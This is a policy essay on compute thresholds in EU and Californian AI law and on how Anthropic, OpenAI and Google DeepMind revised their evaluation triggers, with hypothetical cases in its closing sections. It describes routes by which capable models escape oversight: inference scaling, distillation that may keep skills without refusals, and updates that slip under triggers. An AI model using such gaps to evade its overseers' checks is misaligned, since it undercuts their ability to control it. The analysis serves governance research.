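If a second company had done the reinforcement learning, its status would depend on what it knew about the original model's compute. With full information, it would narrowly avoid becoming a provider, because its 2 × 10^24 FLOP is exactly a third of the original's 6 × 10^24 and the rule requires more than a third. If it had no way of knowing or estimating the original's compute, the threshold would be a third of 10^23 FLOP, the fallback for a base model without systemic risk. The modification used 60 times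 that amount, so the company would have the ordinary duties of a provider, such as documentation, but not the systemic-risk ones.

R1 is a real case of this kind. Caparelli Piochi puts its training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and notes that it matched o1's reported performance. He presents it as an example of extended inference making up for less training, but this is only part of the explanation because reinforcement learning had also improved R1's weights. A lower threshold would have covered R1, but no training threshold can cover an improvement that comes only from a user running more inference.

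### Ord's argument against relying on thresholds

Ord's argument concerns that second kind of improvement. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Regulators use training compute to pick out the few models that may be dangerous, which works only as long as capability follows training compute.
2. More inference compute can make a finished model perform better without adding to its training compute.
3. The improvement can be large enough to lift a model from below the threshold to the level of models above it.
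4. Someone can afford the extra inference, at least for a few important tasks.
5. So a model below the threshold may be as dangerous in use as one above it.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the argument depends mostly on the third. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like a model trained with 10^27. He relies on earlier research which found that ten times as much inference helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining. Multiplying inference by 10,000 means four tenfold increases, so the gain could be equivalent to 81 (3^4) to 10,000 times as much pretraining. His example needs a gain of 1,000x, or about 5.6x per tenfold increase, which is well within the 3x to 10x range. With a gain of only 81x, the model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European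 threshold but below the Californian one.

The same research found that gains often level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. Ord replies that companies are finding ways to use much more, and notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But these are different models, so the comparison does not show how far either could improve through more inference compute alone. When ARC Prize gave the o3 preview 172 times as much compute, its score rose by 12 points.

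The fourth step is plausible for a few valuable tasks. An answer that normally costs one cent would cost $100 with 10,000 times the inference compute, and a determined attacker could afford that.

Ord became more cautious about the conclusion during 2025. In February he expected rapid growth in inference-at-deployment to "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". In the October abstract, he wrote that it would "potentially undermine" measures that rely on these thresholds. He also argued in October that regulators need not abandon the thresholds, because heavily trained models also benefit from extra inference, and the most capable models will probably still be those that use the most compute.

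### How far extra inference can carry a smaller model

Ruiloba Portilla wrote his August 2026 reply to Ord as a fellow of MIRI's technical governance team, though the reply does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. The team has a direct interest in how far inference can replace training, because it has proposed an international agreement with much lower thresholds than current law. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require supervision of those above 10^22, and separately ban post-training above 10^23. If inference could replace training without limit, such an agreement would not hold back dangerous abilities for long.

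The reply's main argument is that a model's training limits how much it can gain from extra inference, since scores level off and models with more training stay ahead at any given budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that thresholds remain useful but should allow for improvements from inference.

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord hardly disagree, though, about how much extra inference makes up for less training. By Ruiloba Portilla's figures, a model needs 14 to 25 times as much inference to make up for a tenfold cut in training. At those rates, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in inference would raise a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to the level of one trained with between 7 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is almost exactly Ord's example. They disagree about whether a model's scores would keep rising through such a large increase in tokens or level off first.

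Ruiloba Portilla has better evidence on this than Ord, but it comes from single runs on benchmarks, mostly in science and mathematics. He acknowledges that it leaves out repeated sampling with a filter to select the best result. This is the method that helps most in hacking, where an attacker can see which attempt worked. In AISI's tests, newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget, which also suggests that the levelling-off point is higher in hacking than a typical benchmark run would show. Ruiloba Portilla also found that the largest useful budget has generally grown over time.

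Ruiloba Portilla's finding that better-trained models always score higher is reassuring only if the aim is to identify the best model. A safety regulator may care more about whether a smaller model can reach a fixed level of danger. On the science test, models of about 10^24 FLOP reached the 70% reference score with about 14 times as many tokens. The extra cost would not be a barrier for long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that the price of running a broad set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls about 73-fold a year, which would erase a fourteenfold cost disadvantage in about seven months. He also cites an Epoch AI estimate that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Even at the 9-fold rate, the disadvantage would disappear in about 14 months.

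He is more worried about Ord's other scenario, in which models generate data to train better models of the same size. European law covers this better, since compute used to generate private data counts towards the total. But Ord points out that oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market, so a developer might greatly improve its best model before outsiders knew. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap somewhat. A company must notify the Commission before training ends if it can foresee crossing the threshold, and a model can count as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a service it sells.

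### Thresholds as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute should be used as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Many defenders of thresholds never claimed that it measures danger. Regulators would decide what safeguards a flagged model needs based on tests of the model itself. Flagging some harmless models does little harm, since testing will clear them, but failing to flag a dangerous one is a serious error.

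The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker worries about those errors. *Beyond Training* summarises her argument as saying that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that risk does not always rise with compute, and that thresholds ignore what happens when people use a model. She made this argument in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a useful first screen but concludes that they should be combined with other measures.

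It also lists four ways to build a powerful model while staying under a threshold, from work by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller pretrained model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The Commission's counting method covers much of the first three, because a developer that builds on existing weights must include the compute used to produce them, but it does not cover the use of more inference.

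Under the European law, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it could in principle have designated a model like R1. According to Ord, California has no such option.

However, designation depends on somebody noticing the model. The only current triggers for notifying the Commission are based on compute, so a developer need not report a model below the threshold, even if it knows the model is among the best in the world. The systemic-risk duties begin when the Commission tells the provider that it has designated the model. If the weights are published, this could be weeks or months after thousands of people have downloaded them.

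The Commission must also adjust the figure itself when technological developments make this necessary, according to its *General FAQ*. If the purpose is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, the figure has to fall as training methods improve. Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency increases tenfold each year, and at that rate an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take 10^24 a year from now. If the purpose is to catch only the most advanced models, the figure has to rise as the leading developers use more compute. The Commission has adopted the second reading, since it does not regard "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A model among the world's best in 2025 could therefore drop out of the category by 2028 while remaining just as useful to a criminal.

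### Proposals for changing the rule

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute in any measure of performance, because developers can trade it against training compute. Adding it to a legal total would work badly, however. A model like V3, which starts at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would need about 90 trillion tokens of use to reach the European threshold. Millions of people asking harmless questions could get it there, while one successful attack using 50 million tokens would cover less than a millionth of the gap. The danger depends on how much compute goes into a single task, which a developer can't know when it trains the model.

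Ord considers a threshold in two parts. The law would cover models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developers had trained them to make use of a lot of inference. Applied to the invented model and to R1, the various rules give different answers:

| Rule | 6 × 10^24 base with 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
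| EU, 10^25 in total | not covered, unless designated | not covered, unless designated |
| California, 10^26 in total | not covered | not covered |
| Ord's two-part threshold | covered | covered |
| MIRI team's ban above 10^24 | banned | banned |
| MIRI team's limit of 10^23 on post-training | banned | at or below the limit, by its reinforcement learning |

Ord's version covers both models without requiring anyone to convert test scores into compute. He concedes that it would be more complicated and would blur the clear line that makes thresholds attractive. Regulators would have to decide how much reasoning training counts, and most new language models may soon receive some. If they do, the threshold would in effect drop from 10^26 to 10^24, and the law would cover many more developers, including some that could not easily afford extensive safety tests.

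Caparelli Piochi would leave the threshold where it is and regulate how companies use the model. Developers would declare their largest reasoning budget, test the model at that budget, keep full records of its reasoning in high-risk applications, and let auditors read those records on request. Signed technical specifications and logs would let a regulator check whether the declared budget was accurate. He acknowledges that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer, so the records might mislead an auditor.

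He proposes adding these rules to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. That would improve the tests of models above the compute threshold, but the code's safety commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, so they still wouldn't cover R1, his own example of the problem. His other proposal, to add the rules to the test procedures of government AI safety institutes, could cover R1 because an institute can choose to test a model of any size.

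Ord notes that the code already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model, which is part of what he wants. *Beyond Training* describes the AI Act as not addressing inference. That is true of the threshold, but some European testing requirements now do address it.

A more radical alternative is to regulate companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan examined this in their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and it would be covered however it divided that money between pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and generating data. Such a law could also reach models that a company uses only internally. Ord sees this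 as a reason to consider the approach, because outsiders may otherwise not learn of rapid progress inside a company.

A spending threshold could miss a small company with a powerful model. DeepSeek's reported chip costs for V3 and R1 total just under $6 million, although its full research spending must have been higher. A company that modifies published weights may spend even less. A spending threshold would therefore work best alongside a test of the model's abilities, with either one enough to bring a developer under the law. California instead requires developers to meet both a revenue and a compute threshold before its main duties apply.

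### OpenAI's two frameworks

These laws have also brought compute thresholds into OpenAI's own documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it covers only models that meet the legal definitions. OpenAI also maintains its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it says "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". If OpenAI trained the 8 × 10^24 FLOP model, the Frontier Governance Framework would not apply to it, but the Preparedness Framework might.

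The legal document is broader in other respects. It includes "harmful manipulation" as one of its four risks, although OpenAI had stopped rating persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. This may not lead to much more testing, since OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI's rules for when it must reassess a covered model do not depend on compute. At least every six months, the company decides whether to update the risk report for each of its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer. For models under the EU law, it will update the report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds,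 for example because further post-training has materially changed what the model can do. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version or suspects that the risk has changed. Under these rules, a capability gain from reinforcement learning could prompt a new assessment even if the training added almost no compute, provided that OpenAI noticed the gain and judged it material.

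## How developers rewrote their evaluation triggers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI removed the compute multiples from their policies within about seven months of o1's announcement. Anthropic kept its fourfold rule until February 2026, then replaced it with regular public reports on risk.

| Policy | Compute multiple | Time rule | Other triggers | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 4x, judged by automated tests | six months of accumulated enhancements | discretion of the responsible officer | quarterly tests left too little time to improve the tests |
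| Google DeepMind 2, February 2025 | none | regular tests, no figure | exceptional rise in capability | none for the trigger |
| Anthropic 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | 4x | six months | as in 2.0 | trigger unchanged |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | none | none | planned release, much more capable agent, unexpected jump | none for dropping the 2x rule |
| Google DeepMind 3, September 2025 | none | none | first outside release, later version with a material gain | none for the trigger |
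| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | none | Risk Report every 3–6 months | "significantly more capable" public model, riskier internal model | ambiguous thresholds, little government action, safeguards that one company cannot provide alone |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | none | as in 3.0, but reports may stop 30 days short of publication | as in 3.0, with a different basis for comparison | easier to make each report thorough |

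### Anthropic's six-month rule

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a quick one only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested. A model met that standard if its effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, had risen fourfold, or if six calendar months' worth of fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated since the last full test. The executive responsible for the policy could also order a full assessment at any time.

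A planned release was not one of the two conditions, so if a new model met neither, Anthropic could release it after the quick assessment alone.

Anthropic said the previous three-month interval had forced its teams to run tests often instead of making them more thorough. This is believable because the company had just admitted that some of its latest tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. But the longer interval would not have fitted within the old sixfold safety buffer. Anthropic estimated that post-training methods add 3x a year, which works out to 1.3x in three months and 1.7x in six. If effective compute also grows almost fourfold between tests, the combined improvement is 5.3x with the old interval and 6.9x with the new one.

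Anthropic removed the buffer in the same revision, so its written policy never contained this conflict. It explained in its change log that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be, and that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. Testers would instead informally forecast how much results would improve before the next round of testing, given further training and better elicitation. If a model fell just below a threshold, the responsible executive could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

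An informal forecast avoids the unsupported precision of a sixfold figure that nobody had validated, but it also makes it harder to show that a company has violated its policy. Because the policy contained a number to compare with its tests, Anthropic could report in 2024 that it had failed to establish the buffer in one domain. With an informal forecast, nobody outside the company can tell whether it was made carelessly.

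The new policy was stricter in one respect. The 2023 version relied on preset tests to warn of dangerous capabilities. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or treat the model as having crossed it. It expected to finish the tests and make that decision within about a month of the trigger. Anthropic later wrote that some models had clearly come close to a threshold without definitely passing it, and that it had applied the stricter safeguards to them as a precaution. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

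Anthropic revised the policy twice more that spring, after releasing its first reasoning model, but did not change the trigger. In March it split its threshold for automated AI research into two levels and added a new threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes. In May it narrowed the range of insiders it had to protect a model's weights from. Throughout the sixteen months that version 2 lasted, Anthropic measured post-training progress by elapsed time, although post-training had become one of the main sources of new capability.

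### OpenAI and Google DeepMind drop their multiples

In February 2025 Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework, which omits the sixfold and three-month rules. The company now intended to regularly test its most powerful models and any model that showed an exceptional rise in capability. It would set the alarm level of each test to give warning before the next round, and test more often if rapid progress made that margin too small.

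The second version keeps the logic of the original schedule but removes the numbers. Google DeepMind released it just as the first was due to take effect, so the sixfold rule may never have prompted a test. The company presented the revision mainly as an improvement to its security and deployment measures and did not explain why it removed the figures.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, ties risk assessment more closely to deployment. The company assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it externally, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

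OpenAI's framework of April 2025 went further than Google DeepMind's second version by including neither a compute multiple nor a regular interval. It covers planned releases, much more capable agents, and updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. The last trigger most resembles the old promise to test after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". It is a little easier to apply because it depends on what a model can do, not on how important the underlying discovery was. But OpenAI still has to notice the jump, and the framework does not say how large it must be.

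OpenAI writes in the same framework that advances in reasoning unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". This nearly explains why a rule based on training compute would fail. Yet the framework's change log lists twelve changes and does not mention the removal of the twofold rule.

OpenAI arguably lost little by removing the rule that required a test at every doubling of effective compute, since the rule would have added few tests to those its frequent launches already required. But the removal also ended OpenAI's obligation to test such models whether or not anyone intended to sell them.

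OpenAI later brought back a fixed interval, the six-monthly decision on risk reports, through the Frontier Governance Framework that it wrote for regulators.

A few smaller developers chose different triggers. Naver's framework calls for tests every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold, and uses the amount of compute as an indicator of performance. Magic, a start-up that makes programming models, did not use compute as a proxy. It would begin full dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on a public programming benchmark. This rule counts gains from reasoning directly, but it gives no further warning after a model passes the fixed score.

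### Anthropic turns to risk reports

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, without tying the promise to a compute multiple or a date.

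Two weeks later, Anthropic extended the idea to its whole policy. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's public models and any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

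The company must publish something between reports if it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, or if an internal model is found to pose significant extra risk. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of that risk.

These duties require publishing an analysis, whereas the fourfold rule required testing. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because each Risk Report must include capability evaluation results for the models it covers. But the policy no longer sets a limit on how much a model may improve before it must be tested again.

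It also does not define "significantly more capable". Version 2 attached a number to its similar phrase, "notably more capable". The new phrase works better for reasoning models because it can cover gains from pretraining, reinforcement learning or better tools without expressing them as a multiple of compute. But Anthropic alone decides whether a gain is significant, and outsiders have no figure they can use to dispute its decision.

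The company explained the rewrite at some length in an announcement of the same date. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, the company would apply the safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It gave three reasons why this had not worked well enough:

- The thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected.
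- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- The safeguards for the most capable models might be impossible for one company to provide.

On the first point, Anthropic used biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. On the third point, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

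These are good reasons to reconsider what must happen when a model crosses a threshold. They do not explain why Anthropic abandoned the fourfold rule, which only set when to test models. A company that finds its tests inconclusive might want to run them more often. Anthropic does not mention effective compute or reasoning models in the announcement.

The most likely explanation is that the fourfold rule no longer had much effect on when Anthropic tested its models. Anthropic had long doubted the metric, and it publishes a system card with each new model, so it has to test its public models often anyway. This is an inference, because the company has not published a list of the times the rule led to a full assessment.

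### The amendments of 2026

Anthropic amended version 3 four times in its first five months. The amendments in April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults about the policy, to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Two later changes affected when Anthropic has to report.

The first concerns which models Anthropic compares a new one with. Under version 3.0, it used the models in the latest Risk Report. By version 3.4, it was comparing a new public model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in system cards. This saves the company from explaining the same gain twice. But a series of modest improvements may never add up to a "significant" one if each appears in a system card, so the quality of the system cards matters more than before.

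The rule for internal models became narrower. In the 2026 policy, it at first covered all the risks for which Anthropic has thresholds, including chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, it applies to an internal model only if the model poses greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) or from automated research. Anthropic's only explanation in the change log is that it had refined its approach to such updates. A possible justification is that weapons risks depend mostly on outside users, although a thief could also use a stolen internal model.

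The other change, from July, lets a Risk Report describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic wanted to be thorough without having to add last-minute developments. The change can also lengthen the wait before a report covers a new model. If the company starts using a model the day after the cut-off date and publishes its next report six months after the current one, about seven months can pass before a Risk Report covers the model. The shorter deadlines apply only if Anthropic decides that the model is significantly riskier than earlier ones. For an internal model, the 30-day deadline runs from that decision, whenever the company makes it.

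Anthropic also kept rewriting its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 3, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and a Risk Report that covers such a model must go to an outside reviewer if the public version leaves out important information.

The 2024 policy set this part of the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in one year. Anthropic had estimated yearly growth at 35-fold, so two years' progress in one would be about that much (35² is 1,225). Version 3.0 described the same idea without the number. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because doubling the work put into research does not necessarily double the progress.

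The July version added two conditions. Anthropic must see or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9x. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for 81x (9 × 9).

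Suppose that chip shortages would have slowed progress to 3x a year, but AI research tools bring it back up to 9x. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since 9x equals two years of progress at 3x a year. Under the new wording, Anthropic would still not consider the threshold crossed, because the overall rate is the same as before the shortages. The company explained that it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and that a steady overall rate is not a strong sign of one. It acknowledged that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

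Anthropic has stopped using effective compute to schedule tests, but it still uses a similar measure to illustrate how fast the whole field would have to progress.

### A threshold crossed in advance

The difficulty of applying that threshold became public in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and has a section on unreleased models. The company lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its argument about misalignment. In October 2024, it had still relied on the assumption that capabilities would improve fairly smoothly.

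METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, using a private version and other confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this conclusion on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. Even with unusually good access, an outside reviewer can finish after a company has moved on to its next model.

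Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In one filing, it warned that it might soon reach its threshold for acceleration. It also acknowledged that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. On 10 November, the company filed an amendment saying that it had now met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

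In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, has not met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The definition of the threshold allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. But the rules require an outside review when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and on a literal reading, no existing model has done so. Anthropic could still have the review done, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one.

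Still, a decision based on expected progress is closer to what the drafters of 2023 wanted than most of what replaced their rules. They had tried to schedule tests so that a warning would come before a dangerous model did. In this case, a company declared a threshold met before it had identified a model that crossed it. Its forecast covered progress from all sources, so it did not matter whether the expected gains would come from pretraining or reinforcement learning.

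### Whether reasoning models caused the changes

The evidence that these revisions were a response to o1 varies a good deal from one company to another, although the dates of all of them fit that explanation.

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. It said that reasoning had reduced the training needed for new capabilities and that some updates no longer took a major training run, which suggests that it no longer saw growth in compute as a useful signal. But OpenAI never said this was why it removed the rule, and it may also have wanted to release models faster. Each additional trigger can delay a launch, and one that is hard to measure can also cause disputes over whether a launch has to wait.

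There is little evidence beyond timing that reasoning models led Google DeepMind to change its evaluation triggers. It removed its figures about two months after it released its first reasoning model and a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1. It may have concluded that a sixfold rule had become useless, or it may have found the rule awkward to apply as the deadline approached.

Anthropic's version 2.0 is the weakest case for the influence of reasoning models, although it took effect only 33 days after the release of o1-preview. Anthropic doubled the interval between tests, whereas a company worried about sudden gains from post-training would normally test more often. On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic still saw capabilities improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it had concluded from the first year that its policy needed more flexibility. This suggests that the changes came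 from a year of testing on a tight schedule rather than from a new kind of model. The change log says that methods can become outdated, which would apply to reasoning models, but it gives no example.

Reasoning training may have contributed indirectly to version 3.0. It probably helped Anthropic's models pass the quick biology tests, which added to the ambiguity the company complained about. But the same ambiguity would have arisen, perhaps later, if the models had improved through pretraining alone. Anthropic's other two reasons, politics and the cost of safeguards, have nothing to do with how a model became capable.

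The incentives also changed as models approached the higher thresholds. Under version 2, a finding that a model needed stronger safeguards could stop Anthropic from releasing it or training a more capable one until those safeguards were in place. If the safeguards might be impossible, the company had a strong reason to avoid that finding, and its tests were becoming subjective enough that it could decide either way. Anthropic recognised part of this problem, writing that it could have defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

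Version 3 made it easier to admit that a threshold had been crossed, because the admission no longer leads automatically to a halt. This weaker obligation to act may be one reason Anthropic was willing to make such a statement in November 2026, although securities law also penalises companies that mislead investors about known risks.

### The charge of weakening

Critics have objected most to that weaker obligation. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also complained that the separate framework it wrote for regulators has no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the company by listing costly decisions it had made, including its support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological content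 and its delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

Such a list is evidence about Anthropic's intentions, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that a once-binding promise now depends on the company's judgement.

Anthropic defends itself more directly in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore promises to delay only under certain conditions. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument,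 it will delay until it matches them.

These conditions are hard to meet. Laboratories keep unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies. Neither promise requires it to act when the evidence is unclear, or in the common situation where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards.

Calvin's charge is therefore largely right about the wording, although the change was less sudden than it sounds. A footnote in the 2024 policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Version 3 made this exception central to the policy.

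Some changes made it easier for others to check Anthropic's reasoning. Under version 2, the company published summaries of its capability reports. It now publishes the Risk Reports themselves, with redactions, and must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides something important, but the July amendment reduced how many of them must see the fully unredacted report. Previously everyone with regular clearance had to receive it, and now at least 200 employees must. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the material and the company's growth.

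The policy also lets Anthropic pause when no rule requires it, as an April amendment made explicit. The company has since postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 to strengthen its safeguards first. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei denied that any safety incident had prompted the delay. He considered at least six weeks a substantial sacrifice in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that Anthropic can still pause without a binding rule, but it does not oblige the company to do so again.

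Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would bind all the leading developers and so remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic cites in its own policy. According to Mathur, the principles would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and before their staff use it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and could block training, internal use or release. Amodei's triggers are the start of training and the first use of a model, both of which a developer can recognise without measuring anything.

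Anthropic has also begun to assess significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, checking whether they are safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models. OpenAI's abandoned promise to test after a major breakthrough was similar, but Anthropic's assessment comes before the technique reaches a new model. In 2024, this practice would have applied to reinforcement learning on checkable problems before the first large training run, if someone had recognised how significant the technique was.

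## Triggers based on time, capability or release, tested on hard cases

A developer can recognise both of Amodei's proposed triggers without measuring anything, but a model can change a great deal between the start of training and its first use, and again after release. Companies have used four triggers to decide when such changes call for new tests: growth in compute, elapsed time, a measured jump in capability, and a planned release. Most policies combine several of these, so considering each one separately makes it easier to see what it contributes.

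### The four triggers

| Trigger | Example of a rule | What the developer must know | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | full tests at 4x the training compute of the last fully tested model | operations used so far | almost nothing without the training records |
| Elapsed time | full tests every three months | date of the last full tests | whether tests are late, if the company publishes the dates |
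| Capability jump | full tests when a benchmark score rises 10 points | current score | scores of released models on public benchmarks |
| Planned release | full tests before customers get access | its own launch plans | whether a test report came out with the model |

Compute here means raw operations. A developer that uses effective compute has to measure performance first, so its rule works like a capability trigger.

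Before training starts, the developer can calculate when the compute rule will fire. The three-month rule fires on a known date whether or not the model has changed, and the release rule fires shortly before a launch. Only the capability rule fires because the model has improved, but it fires after the improvement and only if someone runs the benchmark.

Outsiders can check less in practice than the table suggests. OpenAI's early cards for its reasoning models gave no test dates, and the company took two weeks to disclose that o1's dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier version of the model.

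### Four hard cases

In each of these invented cases, a company starts with a fully tested model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 50 out of 100 on an automated benchmark.

- The company releases six updates, one a month. Each adds 3% to the training compute and 4 points to the score.
- The company trains a small model on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation. The small model takes a twentieth of the compute and also scores 50.
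- The weights stay the same, but better software for running the model as an agent raises its score to 70.
- The company gives the model 21 weeks of reinforcement learning, which adds 40% to the training compute and 2 points a week to the score. Staff use the result, but customers never do.

| Case | 4x compute | Three months | 10-point jump | Planned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six small updates | no (1.2x in total) | yes, around the third update | only if compared with the last fully tested model | yes, if every update counts as a release |
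| Distilled model | no (0.05x) | yes, but perhaps after launch | only if compared with earlier small models | yes |
| Better tools | no (1.0x) | yes, if the rule covers finished models | only if someone reruns the benchmark with the tools | only if new tools count as a release |
| Reinforcement learning, never released | no (1.4x) | yes, in week 13 | yes, if the company tests during the run | no |

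A trigger based on raw compute misses all four cases, though these cases favour the other triggers. If the company had instead planned a pretraining run ten times as large as its last one, it would have known before training began when the compute rule required the first test. The release rule would not have required a test until training was over.

### Updates, small models and new tools

For the small updates, the result depends on which model the company uses for comparison. No update gains 10 points over the previous version, but the third is 12 points above the last fully tested model. Measuring from that model also makes the gain easier to distinguish from chance. On a benchmark of 400 questions, chance alone makes the difference between two scores near 50 vary by about 3.5 points, so a 12-point gain is almost certainly not luck, though a 4-point gain could easily be.

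METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary developer, allows lighter tests for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full assessment itself, unless it was on the market before 10 July 2025. A developer therefore can't justify a chain of lightly tested updates by comparing each one with the last. The sample policy draws mainly on the EU's code of practice, and METR notes that it is not necessarily the organisation's ideal.

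The distilled model may not need a full round of tests if the large model was safe enough and the small one is no more capable. Under METR's draft, the developer could test the small model more lightly, provided the developer finds no new ways for it to cause harm and no other differences that might materially increase the risk.

Equal scores don't guarantee that. A model with a twentieth as many active parameters costs roughly a twentieth as much to run per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make about twenty times as many attempts. The small model may also have learned the large model's skills without its refusals, and the company may intend to publish the small model's weights. A different company that did the distillation would usually lack the access to the large model's weights and training details that METR's draft requires, so it could not use the large model as its reference.

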